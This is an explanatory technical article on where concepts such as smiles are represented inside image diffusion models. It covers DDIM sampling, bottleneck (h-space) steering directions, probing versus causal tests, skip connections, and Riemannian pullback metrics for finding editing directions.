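# Where concepts are represented in image diffusion models: bottleneck directions, Riemannian geometry and sparse autoencoders

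## What would it mean for a concept to have a place inside a diffusion model?

An image diffusion model is a neural network that makes pictures by removing noise. Generation starts with a grid of random numbers. The network estimates the noise in the grid, a fixed rule removes some of it, and these two steps repeat tens or hundreds of times until a picture is left. Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 2 and Imagen are examples.

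At every pass the network computes intermediate numbers, called activations, which anyone with access to the model can change while it runs. For example, adding one vector to the activations makes a face smile, and suppressing another removes a horse. Whether this means the smile was located where the change took effect depends on how these models work and on what "located" means.

### From picture to noise and back

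Training starts by spoiling pictures. Take a clean image $x_0$ and a grid of random noise $n$ of the same size. The noisy image at timestep $t$ is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,n$$

where $\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 at the first timestep to nearly 0 at the last, $T$. When $\alpha_t$ is 0.25, for example, the picture is at half strength and the noise at about 0.87. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, used a thousand timesteps (they write $\bar\alpha_t$ for what is $\alpha_t$ here). Because the formula jumps straight to any timestep, training is simple: pick an image, a timestep and some noise, mix them, and adjust the network so that its output $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$ comes closer to $n$. One set of weights serves all thousand timesteps, with $t$ as an extra input.

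So the network's output is an estimate of noise and never a picture. An estimate of the noise does, however, imply an estimate of the picture, which comes from solving the equation above for $x_0$:

$$P_t = \frac{x_t}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} - \sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$$

This is the "predicted $x_0$". Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, built a sampling method on it that most of the editing work uses, DDIM for short. One DDIM step is

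$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\,P_t + D_t, \qquad D_t = \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$$

The sampling step estimates the finished picture, then adds back as much noise as timestep $t-1$ should have, using the network's own noise estimate. Song and colleagues call $D_t$ the "direction pointing to $x_t$". The noise estimate enters $P_t$ with a minus sign and $D_t$ with a plus sign, so editing the picture by shifting the predicted noise in both terms has little effect. Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2023) showed in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space* that the two shifts almost cancel.

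The original sampling method of Ho and colleagues adds fresh random noise at every step. DDIM doesn't, so the starting noise $x_T$ alone determines the result. Song and colleagues found that the same $x_T$ gives pictures that differ only in detail, whether the model takes 20 steps or 1,000.

A deterministic process can also run in reverse. DDIM inversion starts from a photograph and works upward through the timesteps to an $x_T$ from which the model will regenerate that photograph. The result is approximate, because going from $x_{t-1}$ to $x_t$ requires the network's prediction at $x_t$, which can't be computed until $x_t$ is known. As *DIA* (2025) explains, the method uses the prediction at $x_{t-1}$ instead. The error is small when there are many small steps. When Song and colleagues encoded and decoded the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs, the mean squared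 error (with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1) fell from 0.014 with 10 steps to 0.0001 with 500. Inversion makes it possible to edit a real person's portrait. For example, inverting the photograph and running the generation again with one change to the activations can produce a picture of the same person smiling.

Many models run the diffusion process on a compressed version of the image. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, first trained an autoencoder, a network that shrinks an image to a small grid of numbers and expands it again. They then ran diffusion on the small grid. Stable Diffusion follows this design and turns an image of 512 by 512 pixels into a grid of 64 by 64. The equations are the same, so $x_t$ can stand for either the pixels or the compressed grid.

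### The U-Net and the route of the prompt

Most of these studies use a U-Net, a network that Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox designed for medical images in *U-Net* (2015). Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX replace it with a transformer (*Ultra-High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, 2025). A U-Net has an encoder, which shrinks the grid in stages while giving each position more numbers, and a decoder, which enlarges it again. The bottleneck, with its feature map $h_t$, lies between them. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues, 2023) studies a face model whose encoder shrinks an image of 256 by 256 pixels in three colours to 8 by 8 positions with 512 numbers each, which makes 32,768 numbers, a sixth as many as in the image.

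Some information bypasses the bottleneck, despite its name. Skip connections copy the encoder's feature maps at each size directly to the decoder stage of the same size, so the output depends on $x_t$ as well as on $h_t$. Haas and colleagues showed this by exchanging the bottleneck activations of two generated faces at every timestep while holding all the random noise fixed. Gender and other high-level traits switched between the images, but the backgrounds did not.

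The skip connections seem to carry different information at different timesteps. *Unified Backbone Refinement for Diffusion Models via Internal-Latent Analysis* (2026) reports that amplifying them in the middle and late steps sharpens faint contours, which suggests that they carry fine detail in those steps. In the early steps, when the picture's overall structure forms, the parts of the U-Net have less distinct roles.

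A written prompt enters by another route. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word. Stable Diffusion borrows its encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions; *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) puts it at 123 million parameters, against about 860 million for the U-Net. The vectors then reach the U-Net through cross-attention layers, which compute

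$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The queries $Q$ come from the image features, the keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the encoded prompt, and $d$ is the dimension of a query vector. The layer compares the query at each position in the image grid with the key of every word, then gives that position a mixture of the words' values, weighted by how well the query and keys match. For the prompt "a smiling woman", positions near the mouth can receive a large share of the value vector for "smiling". The network has cross-attention layers at several resolutions, so the prompt enters repeatedly during a single pass. The face models of Kwon and Haas take no prompt, so the smiles they generate must have another source.

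### The candidate places

There are, then, quite a few places where one might look for a smile.

| Place | What it is | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Starting noise, $x_T$ | The random grid from which generation begins | With each image |
| Noisy image, $x_t$ | The partly denoised grid that enters the network | At each timestep |
| Predicted noise | The output of the U-Net | At each timestep |
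| Bottleneck, $h_t$ | The deepest feature map | At each timestep |
| Outputs of other blocks | Feature maps and attention outputs in the encoder and decoder | At each timestep |
| Text embedding | The encoded prompt | With each prompt |
| Weights | The numbers that training sets | Not during use |

Only the weights are fixed. Everything else in the table is created anew for each image or prompt, so an edit to it lasts for one generation, while an edit to the weights affects every later image. Weights and layer outputs also hold a concept in different senses. A layer's weights may contribute to the model's ability to draw smiles even while it is drawing a teapot, but the layer's output can contain a smile only when there is one to draw.

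The same concept can be present in more than one of these places. In a model without a prompt, $x_t$ determines $h_t$, and under DDIM $x_T$ determines both. So anything found in the bottleneck was already present upstream, perhaps in a form that is much harder to read.

### Detection, steering and necessity

In a modest sense, a face model represents smiles in its bottleneck if one can detect them from the activations there, $h_t$. The usual test is a linear probe. Researchers record $h_t$ for a few hundred faces, label each face as smiling or not, and fit a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations. If the classifier works on new faces, the bottleneck contains information about smiling.

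However, a concept can easily count as present. Under DDIM, the starting noise determines whether the face will smile, even though it looks like static, so a probe complex enough to run the diffusion model internally would detect the smile in the noise. Researchers therefore keep their probes simple and compare them with controls. *Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026) repeats the standard warning that expressive probes can decode properties the model does not use.

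Even a simple probe shows only that activations correlate with a concept. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on Stable Diffusion's activations to outline the main object in an image. At the last of 15 steps, the average overlap between the probe's outline and the object was 0.85, where 1 is perfect. The best score on a copy of the network with random weights was 0.30. They then altered the activations until the probe placed the object in a new position. When they did this in decoder layers during the first five steps, the object in the finished image moved too, and its median overlap with the intended position was 0.69, against 0.46 for the baseline. In the late steps, the same kind of change could not effectively move the object, although the probes read its position at least as well there. By then the noisy image already fixes the layout,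 and the activations only reflect it. A probe could likewise read a smile from late activations that no longer affect the mouth.

The bolder claim is that one can change the smile by editing the bottleneck. Haas and colleagues took the difference between the bottleneck activations of a smiling and an unsmiling person and added it to those of a third person, who then smiled in the generated image. Unlike a probe, this gives causal evidence that the rest of the network responds to such a change. It does not show whether the model relies on this route when it draws a smile without intervention, or whether there are other routes. Haas and colleagues also found a smile direction in the starting noise, so one attribute can be steered from more than one place. Finding that direction took more than 200 labelled examples, whereas the bottleneck needed a few.

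A much stronger claim is that the bottleneck is necessary, meaning that the model cannot produce a smile without it. Even a perfect probe or a perfect steering vector would not establish this. The decoder might get all the information it needs for the mouth through the skip connections while the bottleneck carries a redundant copy, and a vector that exaggerates the copy could still make the face smile. Testing necessity requires removing the component and checking what the model can still generate.

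Kim, Song and colleagues came close to this in *BK-SDM* (2023), while trying to make Stable Diffusion smaller. When they deleted the entire middle stage of its U-Net, which holds 11% of the U-Net's parameters, and did not retrain the rest, they found no noticeable drop in image quality. They also retrained two smaller models whose designs differ only in whether they keep the middle stage. The model that kept it did better on both measures, scoring 15.76 against 16.98 on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better), and 33.79 against 31.68 on the Inception Score (higher is better). A later compact model, *NanoSD* (2026), leaves out the middle stage together with the deepest encoder and decoder stages on either side of it.

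It is less clear how far this result applies to smiles. The scores measure image quality over tens of thousands of everyday captions, so a model could keep its scores and still lose the ability to produce a particular expression. When Kim and colleagues deleted only the middle stage, they also kept the neighbouring stages, which work at the same low resolution. Their smallest models lack those stages too, but these models were retrained, which tests whether a network can learn to do without them. Stable Diffusion also takes prompts, unlike the face models in which the smile vectors worked. Still, given this result, we can't safely assume that a model needs a stage just because steering works well there.

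Necessity can be trivially true, since deleting the final layer stops the model from drawing anything, including smiles. The claim that a smile is localised requires that removing a small part of the model takes away the smile and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. Deleting or adding something can also push the network into an out-of-distribution activation, one unlike any it produces without intervention. A ruined picture may then show only that the next layer received an unusual input. Haas and colleagues saw this with random vectors in the bottleneck, which had little effect at the length of a meaningful edit and quickly degraded the image when made longer.

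### Directions, regions and distributed representations

The smile vector above is an example of a direction. The edited activation is $h_t + \gamma v_t$, where $v_t$ is the direction and $\gamma$ sets the strength. Saying that a smile *is* a direction is a fairly strong claim about the geometry, because it implies that the same vector should work on every face and that a larger $\gamma$ should give a broader smile. Sparse autoencoders are based on a related idea, that an activation is a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary.

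A region is a looser idea. Here it means the set of all activations that lead to a smiling face, not an area of the picture. The region may be curved or have several separate parts. The shortest path into it would then differ from face to face, and a vector that adds a smile to one person could give odd results on another.

In a distributed representation, many components each carry part of the concept, or several carry it redundantly, and no single one is decisive. A direction in the bottleneck is normally spread over thousands of that layer's 32,768 numbers, but it still belongs to one layer. A smile might also be spread over layers and timesteps, and this second kind of spreading makes a concept harder to erase.

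*From Edges to Depth* (2026), a study of networks that recognise images, gives a test for the first kind. Its probe reads the distance of objects along a direction $\hat w$ of length 1. The experiment removes that direction from every activation, $h' = h - (h\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w$, then does the same with ten random directions. If removing $\hat w$ does far more damage than removing a random direction, the information is concentrated there. A further experiment changes the direction at one layer and tracks the effect through later ones. If the effect persists, later layers are passing the information along; if it fades, they are recomputing it from the rest of the activation. A diffusion model has even more opportunity for such recovery, since each step's output is passed to the next. A smile suppressed at one timestep can return at the next if the noisy image still contains enough of it.

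## Are concepts directions in the U-Net bottleneck?

Much of the case for treating a concept as a direction comes from the asymmetric reverse process (Asyrp), a method Kwon and colleagues devised for editing photographs without retraining the model. They named the space of bottleneck activations h-space. Asyrp changes both where in the network the edit is made and how a sampling step uses the network's output. Only the location of the edit is relevant to where a concept such as a smile is represented, but the change to the sampling step explains why simply editing the output fails.

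### Why a shift in the predicted noise cancels out

Suppose an edit adds a vector $\Delta\epsilon$ to the noise estimate in both $P_t$ and $D_t$. Then $x_{t-1}$ changes by

$$\Delta x_{t-1} = \left(-\frac{\sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\,\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\right)\Delta\epsilon$$

Let $\beta_t$ be the small share of noise that timestep $t$ adds when training spoils a picture, so that $\alpha_t = (1-\beta_t)\,\alpha_{t-1}$. Substituting for $\alpha_{t-1}$ gives

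$$\Delta x_{t-1} = \frac{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t-\beta_t}-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\,\Delta\epsilon$$

The quantities under the two square roots in the numerator differ only by $\beta_t$, so the roots nearly cancel. For $\alpha_t = 0.5$ and $\beta_t = 0.01$, the shift in $P_t$ contributes about $-0.711\,\Delta\epsilon$ and the shift in $D_t$ contributes about $+0.704\,\Delta\epsilon$, which leaves a net coefficient of about $-0.007$. Asyrp shifts only $P_t$, so its coefficient is about $-0.71$, about 100 times as large in magnitude.

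The cancellation weakens as steps get larger, and many samplers take large steps to save time. If a sampler covers 25 timesteps in one step at the same noise rate, the net coefficient is about $-0.20$, a quarter of what $P_t$ alone would give. Small remainders can also add up over many steps. Haas and colleagues applied their bottleneck edits to both terms and found that the results closely resembled Asyrp's once they adjusted the edit strength. Their version needs one pass through the network per step, while Asyrp needs two. Directions in the bottleneck therefore work without the asymmetry, which amplifies their effect.

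### From one vector to a small network

With the asymmetry in place, a well-chosen $\Delta\epsilon$ can put a smile on a face. Kwon and colleagues found, however, that a $\Delta\epsilon$ fitted to one photograph distorted others. They therefore moved the edit to the bottleneck. Writing $\epsilon_\theta(x_t\,|\,\Delta h_t)$ for the network's output after adding $\Delta h_t$ to $h_t$, the step becomes

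$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\;P_t\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t\,|\,\Delta h_t)\big) + D_t\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t)\big)$$

The shift itself comes from CLIP, which turns pictures and captions into comparable vectors. Let $\Delta T$ be the difference between CLIP's vectors for "smiling face" and "face", and $\Delta I$ the difference between its vectors for the edited and original predicted images. Training minimises

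$$\lambda_{\text{CLIP}}\left(1-\frac{\Delta I\cdot\Delta T}{\lVert\Delta I\rVert\,\lVert\Delta T\rVert}\right) + \lambda_{\text{recon}}\,\big|P_t^{\text{edit}}-P_t^{\text{source}}\big|$$

The CLIP term is smallest when the picture changes in the same direction as the caption, and the other term penalises any change. The edit applies only during the early part of generation, from $T = 1000$ down to timestep 513 for a smile, or down to 321 for a more drastic change such as a self-portrait by Frida Kahlo. The model then finishes the picture without further changes to the bottleneck.

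Optimising a separate $\Delta h_t$ for every timestep is slow and sensitive to the settings. Kwon and colleagues instead trained a small network, $f_t$, that takes $h_t$ and the timestep and returns $\Delta h_t$. It has two convolution layers, and training it on 1,000 images takes about 20 minutes on three graphics cards.

$f_t$ receives the activations of the particular face, so it can return a different shift for each one. It could succeed even if smiling faces occupied a curved region where no single vector worked for every face. All but one of the paper's experiments use $f_t$, so most of its pictures show that shifting bottleneck activations is a good way to steer the image, which is a weaker claim than that a smile is a direction.

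### The five properties

Kwon and colleagues claim that h-space has five properties, but the evidence for them is uneven. They say that the same shift has the same effect on every image, scaling a shift scales its effect, adding shifts combines their effects, shifts do not degrade image quality, and the shift needed for a given effect is roughly the same at every timestep.

The cleanest test of whether a shift has the same effect on every image is the one experiment that did not use $f_t$. The team optimised a shift to add a smile to a single photograph, then applied it to other photographs, and those people smiled too. They also averaged the output of $f_t$ over 20 images, and the average produced nearly the same edits as the individual shifts. For both results, they showed example pictures but did not report how many edits failed. The averages worked less reliably for changes that take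 a face outside the training data, such as turning it into a Pixar character.

Whether a concept is a single direction in h-space also seems to depend on what the model has learned to generate. In a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by object, h-space did not divide neatly by class. A single orange, many oranges, a cut orange and one piece of orange all had different activations, so "orange" in that model looks more like several regions than one direction. The researchers had to collect similar images before they could train an edit.

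Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models*, looked for directions without using captions or labels. They trained one module to produce a set of shifts and a second network to identify, from the images before and after, which shift had been applied and how strongly. On faces, the second network identified the right shift 93% of the time. Human assessors then saw each shift applied to eight images at nine strengths, and gave it a mark of 1 only if the change was smooth, consistent across all eight images and easy to interpret. The average mark was 0.28 for faces, 0.31 for dogs, 0.36 for anime characters and 0.52 for handwritten digits. The marks are low partly because the team deliberately asked for more shifts than the number of concepts it expected to find. Still, a shift can have a distinctive effect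 without matching anything a person would name.

Wang, Belkin and Wang (2026) give better evidence for a fixed vector in *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models*. They took labelled images, added a little noise, recorded the activations and learned one vector per class that separated it from the rest. They then added that same vector to every image, at many timesteps. On CIFAR-10, 96.6% of the resulting pictures belonged to the intended class, compared with 77.1% for the best method that steers with an ordinary image classifier's gradients at each step. This result is not due to the vector alone, because the method also makes a separate correction to the pixels in the noisiest steps. It also can't be attributed entirely to the bottleneck, because the team usually adds the vector in the last encoder block before it.

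The evidence that concept directions can be scaled and added is weaker. When Kwon and colleagues multiplied the smile shift by a growing factor, the smile grew. Negative factors also worked, although $f_t$ was never trained with them. Combining the shifts for "young", "sad" and "Neanderthal" produced all three changes in one face. Haas and colleagues similarly combined changes of expression, pose, age and eyeglasses. These pictures show an orderly progression, but neither team measured whether doubling the vector doubles the change. In Kwon's test, $f_t$ also recomputes its shift at each step from a face that earlier shifts have already altered, so the total shift need not be proportional to the factor.

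The claim that the bottleneck is robust rests on a comparison with the predicted noise. A random vector as long as the smile shift barely changed the picture when added in the bottleneck, while an equivalent one added to the predicted noise ruined it. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because random numbers added to the predicted noise pass almost directly into the picture. At three times the length, Kwon's random vectors still gave realistic faces with visible changes, but Haas and colleagues found that image quality fell quickly as they lengthened theirs. The two teams used different models and sampling methods, so the bottleneck may tolerate larger disturbances in some models than in others.

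To test consistency over time, Kwon and colleagues averaged the shift over timesteps as well as images and added this one vector throughout the editing interval. The edits were again much the same, differing slightly in details such as hair. But the shift at each timestep moved further from the overall average as generation went on, and they suspected that consistency declines towards the end. For a smile, they had tested only the first half of the process.

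Wang and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern when they compared directions across noise levels. Directions from low and intermediate noise agreed with each other, while those from high noise agreed poorly with the rest. The activations came from photographs with added noise, which may explain this result. Heavy noise removes most traces of a horse from a photograph, so a classifier trained on the resulting activations does little better than chance, and any direction taken from them is unreliable. Activations that the team recorded during generation did predict the final class at high noise. The early steps therefore contain usable information about the class, but adding noise to finished photographs is a poor way to find its direction.

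### Is the bottleneck special?

Kwon and colleagues compared their edits with those of DiffusionCLIP, a method by Gwanghyun Kim and Jong Chul Ye that retrains the whole model for each attribute. They showed 80 people 40 sets of images.

| Edits | Preferred Asyrp for quality | For a natural change of attribute | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces: smiling, sad | 98.4% | 88.1% | 94.9% |
| Faces: Pixar, Neanderthal | 71.6% | 59.8% | 63.1% |
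| Churches: department store, ancient, wooden | 73.2% | 71.8% | 76.8% |

The margin is largest for smiling and sad faces, for which no official DiffusionCLIP model existed and Kwon's team had to train its own. Asyrp also adds fresh noise in the final steps to sharpen detail, which is separate from the bottleneck edit but probably helped its quality scores. Most importantly, the study compares editing the bottleneck with retraining, so it doesn't show whether the bottleneck is better than a neighbouring layer.

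A comparison in the paper's appendix addresses that more directly. The team trained $f_t$ on each layer of the U-Net in turn, tuning the settings for each. In layers 1 to 6 the edit had hardly any visible effect, and after layer 9 it left severe artefacts. Layer 8, the bottleneck, gave the best results. Layers 7 and 9 also produced the desired change, but the paper reports that good settings for them were hard to find. This is evidence that steering is easiest in the middle of the network, though it comes from a single figure of example images. *CASL* (2026), which trains a sparse autoencoder on h-space, makes a stronger claim, citing the comparison as demonstrating that layer 8 contains "the richest and most disentangled semantic information".

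The bottleneck may work well simply because it contains less noise than shallower layers. *Unified Backbone Refinement for Diffusion Models via Internal-Latent Analysis* proves that a convolution that shrinks the grid also reduces random noise, so noise falls with each such convolution on the way to the bottleneck. This should make detection and correction more stable there. The paper cautions that the result does not prove that meaning is concentrated in the bottleneck.

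Other parts of the network also provide directions. *Self-Attention Decomposition For Training Free Diffusion Editing* (2025) derives directions for age, gender and smiling from the weights of the self-attention layers, where positions in the image exchange information. The method needs no example images or further training. Together with the encoder directions of Wang and colleagues, these results are strong evidence that a smile can also be steered from outside the bottleneck.

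### Finding directions without captions

Asyrp uses CLIP to define a smile, so its directions may reflect how CLIP represents faces more than how the diffusion model does. Haas and colleagues found directions using only the diffusion model's activations. They generated many random faces, saved the bottleneck activations and calculated their principal components, which are the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. They did this at each timestep and combined the components of the same rank into one editing direction. Several of these directions changed pose, gender, age or smiling, while random vectors of the same length had very little effect. This suggests that some of the directions along which the activations vary most correspond to attributes people can name.

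Principal components mostly captured changes to the whole face. Smiling was the only change to a small area that the team observed. To find directions that open or close an eye, they had to use the network's derivatives to identify which directions most affect the output for a particular image.

When the target is known in advance, the smile vector taken from two people extends to an average over $n$ pairs of images:

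$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(q_i^{+}-q_i^{-}\right)$$

Here $q_i^{+}$ and $q_i^{-}$ are the bottleneck activations of an image with the attribute and one without. The examples were selected using a classifier's scores for generated faces on 40 attributes. The team also inverted photographs of 100 volunteers with neutral and exaggerated expressions, and the same formula produced directions that gave those expressions to generated faces.

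The trouble with an average difference is that it includes everything that differs between the two groups. If the older faces in the sample are more often male, the age direction will also make faces more male. Haas and colleagues removed the overlap by projection. Given an age direction $v_1$ and a gender direction $v_2$, they subtracted the part of $v_1$ that lies along $v_2$:

$$v_{1\perp 2} = v_1 - \frac{\langle v_1, v_2\rangle}{\lVert v_2\rVert^2}\,v_2$$

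They then edited 100 random faces, repeated this ten times and measured the change in CLIP's score for each attribute.

| Edit | Intended effect: original direction | After projection | Effect on gender: original direction | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Glasses | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| Age | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| Hat | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.02 |

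The original directions were entangled. Adding glasses changed the gender score twice as much as the glasses score, and the smile direction also changed the gender score more than the smile score. Three of the edits changed the gender score by 0.66, the same amount as the gender edit itself, which suggests that this was the most the score could change. Projection reduced the age edit's effect on gender from 0.66 to 0.16, but it also reduced the effect on age from 0.74 to 0.59.

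It did not separate all the attributes. The age edit still changed the glasses score by 0.38, almost as much as before, and the glasses edit's effect on hats rose from 0.14 to 0.36. Edits along perpendicular directions in the bottleneck can still affect each other's attributes in the image because the decoder is nonlinear. Some of the overlap may also be measurement error, if CLIP's scores don't fully distinguish the attributes.

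Faces are also a favourable case because the eyes and mouth are always in about the same place in the training photographs, so a given position in the $8 \times 8$ grid nearly always corresponds to the same part of the face. When Haas and colleagues repeated the search on models that generate churches and bedrooms, the principal components changed the pictures in various ways but were harder to interpret.

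### How researchers use h-space now

Recent methods use the bottleneck without always assuming that a concept is one fixed vector. *FLUID* (Park, Shaheryar and colleagues, 2025) anonymises portraits by replacing the person's identity. It optimises a new vector for every photograph, because each face has its own identity to move away from and no common direction can do this. On the CelebA-HQ set of celebrity portraits, straight-line edits gave an identity distance of 0.845 (0 means that the two faces are identical according to face recognition models) and kept the apparent gender in 88% of cases and the age group in 69%. An alternative that keeps the activation's length constant changed identity slightly less, at 0.802, and kept gender in 91%.

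*GeoNaviDiff* (2026) goes further by training a network to choose a path through h-space based on both the source image and the timestep. In these methods, a direction is valid only near a particular face.

*Debias Anything* (2026) adjusts how often an attribute appears in a face model's images, using a linear function to read the attribute from the bottleneck. For eyeglasses, its measure of distance from the target balance fell from 0.614 to 0.156. When the method instead used a separate vision model to read the attribute from the predicted image, the measure fell only to 0.489, and image quality got worse. Part of the difference arises because the vision model was trained on clean photographs, and the predicted image is an unusual input for it.

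### What takes the other route

Haas and colleagues found that bottleneck swaps leave the background in place. Jeong, Kwon and Uh (2023) tried to use such swaps to edit images in *Training-free Content Injection using h-space in Diffusion Models*. When they replaced one portrait's $h_t$ with another's, the second person appeared with the first portrait's colours and background, but the image was severely distorted.

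They traced the damage to a mismatch with the skip connections. In normal generation, the length of $h_t$ correlates with the length of the skip features that the decoder joins to it, at roughly 0.3 or more, and higher in the early steps. When the two come from different images, the correlation is about zero. A transplant therefore gives the decoder a combination it would not normally receive, even though each part is ordinary on its own. They addressed this by rescaling the new activation to the length of the old one and blending the two along an arc, which preserves the length. This gave a Fréchet Inception Distance of 32.1, against 49.9 for simply adding the activations. The method worked well only in the bottleneck; in other layers it produced artefacts and lost the transplanted content.

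Fifty people then judged which of the two source portraits each feature of the blended face came from.

| Feature | From the portrait that supplied $h_t$ |
|---|---|
| Glasses | 94% |
| Jaw line | 75% |
| Nose | 72% |
| Expression | 63% |
| Eyes | 56% |
| Make-up | 9% |
| Skin colour | 6% |
| Hair colour | 4% |

In this model, information about shape passes mainly through the bottleneck and information about colour mainly around it. The result for expression is less clear than the smile vectors would suggest, because expression came from the other portrait in more than a third of judgements. But the blend kept some of the original $h_t$, and a further correction restored parts of the original picture, so the table understates what a full transplant without that correction might carry over.

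The role of colour may also explain a null result in *Unleashing the Potential of the Semantic Latent Space in Diffusion Models* (2025), a study of how to remove haze from photographs. Replacing the bottleneck features of a clear picture with those of its hazy version hardly changed the output, which the study attributes to the skip connections. Haze mostly affects colour and contrast, so one would expect its effects to pass through those connections. The study could examine the bottleneck features only by training a separate decoder to turn them back into images, which is a form of detection.

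Asyrp has the same limitation. Kwon and colleagues report that it mostly edits the main subject and seldom changes a picture's overall style or the objects at its edges.

*Exploring the Design Factors of Pixel-space Diffusion* (2026) added long skip connections to two transformers, one that compresses its features towards the middle and one with constant width. The Fréchet Inception Distance improved from 3.50 to 3.10 in the first, but stayed about the same in the second, at 3.59 without the connections and 3.63 with them. The skip connections presumably helped the first transformer because compression discards fine detail that the output needs.

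### Stable Diffusion divides the work differently

Nearly all of this concerns models that take no prompt and generate one kind of subject. When Jeong and colleagues tried their method on Stable Diffusion, the effect was less clear. *Training-Free Style and Content Transfer by Leveraging U-Net Skip Connections* (Schaerf, Alfarano and colleagues, 2025) found that swapping Stable Diffusion's bottleneck activations between two images had an "almost imperceptible effect". This agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding that deleting the whole middle stage causes no visible loss of quality.

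The skip connections at the next resolution up, where the grid is 16 by 16, mattered more. In one example, the team generated a picture from a zebra prompt but supplied the features in these connections from a picture of an elephant on the savannah. The result had the elephant's outline and the savannah's layout, with the zebra's stripes and colour scheme. One of these connections alone fixed the structure of the foreground, and together with its neighbour it fixed the layout of the whole picture. The first 500 of 1,000 steps determined the content of the foreground, and the last 500 determined the content of the background.

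This is nearly the reverse of the face models, where the skip connections carry colour and the bottleneck carries shape. One possible reason is that Stable Diffusion's decoder receives the words "a zebra" from the prompt again at several layers after the bottleneck, which gives it another source for the subject and its texture. A face model's decoder has only the bottleneck and the skip connections.

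Yet activations from the same bottleneck are quite informative. In *SCALEX*, Zeng, Chen and Wong (2025) recorded h-space activations in Stable Diffusion 1.5 for prompts such as "a doctor", "a male doctor" and "a female doctor", and checked which gendered version was closer to the neutral one. Chefs, construction workers and police officers were closer to male, and teachers were more balanced. The ranking of professions changed little when the prompts used "man" and "woman" instead (a correlation of 0.92), and the model drew the fewest women for the professions closest to male.

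The team had to switch to a variant of the model that predicts the finished picture in one step to get usable vectors, because activations in ordinary generation were noisy, entangled and dependent on the timestep. They also report steering pictures by adding the average activation for a concept such as curly hair. This does not necessarily contradict Schaerf and colleagues. A swap replaces one ordinary activation with another, while adding an entire average activation to the existing one may produce an out-of-distribution activation that affects the picture much more than the bottleneck normally does.

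## How does Riemannian geometry find directions for editing an image?

The h-space methods add a vector to the bottleneck. *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) instead changes the noisy image $x_t$ and uses the bottleneck only to choose the change. It does this with Riemannian geometry, the mathematics of distance in curved spaces. The method needs no captions, labels or training, and it changes $x_t$ at a single timestep.

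Choosing an editing direction is hard because a noisy 256-by-256-pixel color image contains 196,608 numbers, and adding a random vector to them mostly adds more noise. Ordinary distance doesn't help much, because at high noise two noisy copies of one portrait are nearly as far apart as noisy copies of two different people.

### Manifolds, tangent spaces and metrics

A manifold is a space that looks flat up close but may curve overall. The Earth's surface is an example, because a flat map works well for a town but badly for the whole world. The tangent space at a point is the flat space of directions in which one can move from that point. Each point has its own tangent space, so an arrow that lies flat on the ground in Seoul would have to be turned to lie flat on the ground in Copenhagen.

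A metric assigns a length to each small step, and the length can depend on where the step starts. On a world map, for example, a centimetre near the pole can stand for far fewer kilometres than a centimetre at the equator.

If a space has no useful metric of its own but a smooth function maps it to a space that does, the pullback metric measures a step in the first space by the length of the step it causes in the second. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) writes this metric as $J^\top G J$, where $G$ is the metric on the second space and $J$ is the matrix of the function's derivatives. Researchers had already used pullback metrics to study older image generators, such as generative adversarial networks (GANs). These generators start from a fairly short list of numbers. *Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) points out that the noisy images of a diffusion model,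 by contrast, do not form a low-dimensional space.

Park and colleagues measured steps in $x_t$ by their effect on $h_t$. They assumed that straight-line distance in the bottleneck is meaningful, relying on Kwon and colleagues' evidence that shifts there behave consistently.

### Measuring a step by its effect on the bottleneck

At a given timestep, the encoder half of the U-Net is a function $f$ with $h_t = f(x_t)$. Its Jacobian $J$ has one row for each number in the bottleneck and one column for each number in the noisy image. Each entry gives the rate at which that bottleneck number changes with that image number. A small step $v$ in the noisy image therefore moves the bottleneck by about $Jv$, and the squared pullback length of the step is

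$$\lVert v\rVert_{\text{pb}}^2 = \lVert Jv\rVert^2 = v^\top J^\top J\,v$$

A step that leaves the bottleneck unchanged has length zero, however many pixels it alters.

The method finds the vector $v_1$ of ordinary length 1 with the greatest pullback length, then repeats the search among vectors perpendicular to $v_1$ to find $v_2$, and so on. These are the right singular vectors of $J$. Each satisfies $Jv_i = \sigma_i u_i$, where $u_i$ is the direction in which the bottleneck moves and the singular value $\sigma_i$ is how far it moves per unit step along $v_i$. Park and colleagues normally keep the top 50. The vectors $v_1,\dots,v_{50}$ form a local basis for editing this noisy image, and $u_1,\dots,u_{50}$ span what they call the tangent space in the bottleneck.

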